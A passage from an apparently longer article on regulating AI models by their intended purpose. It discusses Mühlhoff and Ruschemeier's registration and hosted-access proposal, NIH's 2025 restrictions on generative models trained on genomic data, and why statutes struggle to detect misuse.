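A language model is a much harder case because its developer trains it on web pages that people wrote for unrelated purposes, such as sharing recipes, arguing about football or publishing court judgments. The rule on training data also requires the developer to prove the original purpose of each page, which would not be easy. Ruschemeier told heise that large technology companies should have to prove where their data come from, but that she was not particularly hopeful.

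Stating a purpose for the finished model is no easier. If the developer declares that the model is for "answering questions and writing text", the rule permits nearly everything, including guessing an applicant's state of mind from a cover letter. If the authority demands a purpose as specific as data protection law requires, the developer cannot release a general-purpose model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier say that developers should state a model's purpose in advance, whether or not the weights will be public, and that everyone who later modifies or republishes the model should have to keep to that purpose. They expect registration to apply to exceptionally large models, powerful open ones, and those that reach many people through products such as office software. If a model has dangerous secondary uses, the authority could refuse open publication and order hosted access. The developer would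 then be responsible for admitting only users and settings compatible with the model's purpose.

Somebody would still have to choose the purposes. *New preprint* summarises a companion paper that proposes democratic control over where people may use predictive and generative AI, based on identifying beneficial purposes. The purpose would then be a public decision about permitted uses, like the list in the European Health Data Space, rather than a fact about how the model came to exist. That list is short because it concerns one kind of data. A list of everything people may properly do with a language model would either run to thousands of entries or use categories so broad that a recruiter could find one that covered their use.

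If a provider of hosted access were ordered to admit only compatible uses, it would have to recognise them. With millions of customers, it would face the same false alarms and ambiguous requests as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. For general-purpose models, the useful part of the proposal is the pause before publication, because an authority that sees the risk assessment first can keep the most dangerous weights off the internet, even if nobody can say what the model is for.

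### The NIH rule on generative models

UK Biobank has yet to settle whether a model trained on its data is a research result or a copy of the data. NIH settled the question for its restricted genomic data in March 2025, when *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* classed generative models trained on the data, including their weights, as "data derivatives". NIH's agreements already forbade researchers to pass derivatives to anyone the agency had not approved.

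Marsh, the diabetes researcher in the invented case about Ruth's genome, could therefore still train a generative model if NIH had approved that use. But she could share it only with collaborators who were also approved users, and she would have to destroy it when her project closed. She could keep it longer by renewing the project. She could not paste the data into a public chatbot, because that would amount to giving them to the company that runs it.

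NIH presented the restriction as temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a consultation opened in May, described a pause on sharing and keeping the models. The agency worried that a model might memorise volunteers' records and reveal them later. It invited comments until 16 July on how large that risk was and which techniques would reduce it.

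NIH has since published the responses, but it does not appear to have issued the guidance it promised. In December 2025 it proposed a wider revision of its data-sharing policies that did not cover generative models, with comments due by March 2026 (NIH, 2025). The March 2025 notice was still in place in August 2026, so the temporary pause had lasted 17 months.

The December proposal contains a possible model for a permanent rule. Imputation servers fill in gaps in a researcher's genetic data by comparing them with a large reference collection. The researcher uploads data and receives results but never gets the reference collection. NIH asked whether approved researchers should be allowed to run such servers if the servers are protected against attacks designed to extract the underlying data and a federal agency funds or operates them. Running a generative model on a server with the same kind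 of protection would be close to the hosted access that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recommend.

The notice is a broader purpose restriction than theirs in one respect and a narrower one in another. It is meant to prevent leakage, so it bars Marsh from giving her model to a children's hospital as well as from selling it to an insurer, whatever the recipient's purpose. But it mentions only generative models, so it may not cover a model that returns a risk score from a genome, as the depression detector does from a voice. It also burdens honest researchers, who cannot give other scientists a model to check unless those scientists have approval too.

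### Breaches that leave no trace

Statutes clearly improve two of the five conditions for binding. They reach people who never accepted a licence, and they bring fines and court orders that a developer would struggle to obtain. They can also be worded more clearly, as the nudification ban is compared with a ban on content that "may harm" people. Statutes have a much weaker record on detecting breaches.

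Europe's oldest purpose rule, purpose limitation in data protection, is a warning for legislators. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call it "rather toothless" in practice. Organisations decide for themselves whether a new use is compatible with the old one. Data are hard to trace once they have changed hands several times, and individuals rarely sue, because violations are hard to prove and often do them little measurable damage. Possible fines of up to 4% of turnover have not solved these problems. Mühlhoff told heise that the figure was a sensible benchmark, but that authorities had to enforce the rules effectively.

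Whether a new law does better than private terms will depend on the evidence a breach leaves. Fake nudes circulate, and testing reveals a missing marking. But if a recruiter uses a voice detector to screen recorded interviews for depression, the applicant sees only a rejection letter. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. An employer that screens for depression in secret might also withhold that notice, but a former employee who knew about the screening could report the breach of a specific duty to a regulator.

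Statutes also do little about copies. xAI could change Grok for everybody at once, and a court can close a website, but neither step removes an image model from a private computer. NIH can order Marsh to destroy her model, but it largely has to take her word that she did. The law has its best chance before the weights are public, when Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would have an authority decide whether to approve a model. A European authority could decide only for developers within its reach, and if it refused a model, Europeans could still download a similar one from a developer in another country.
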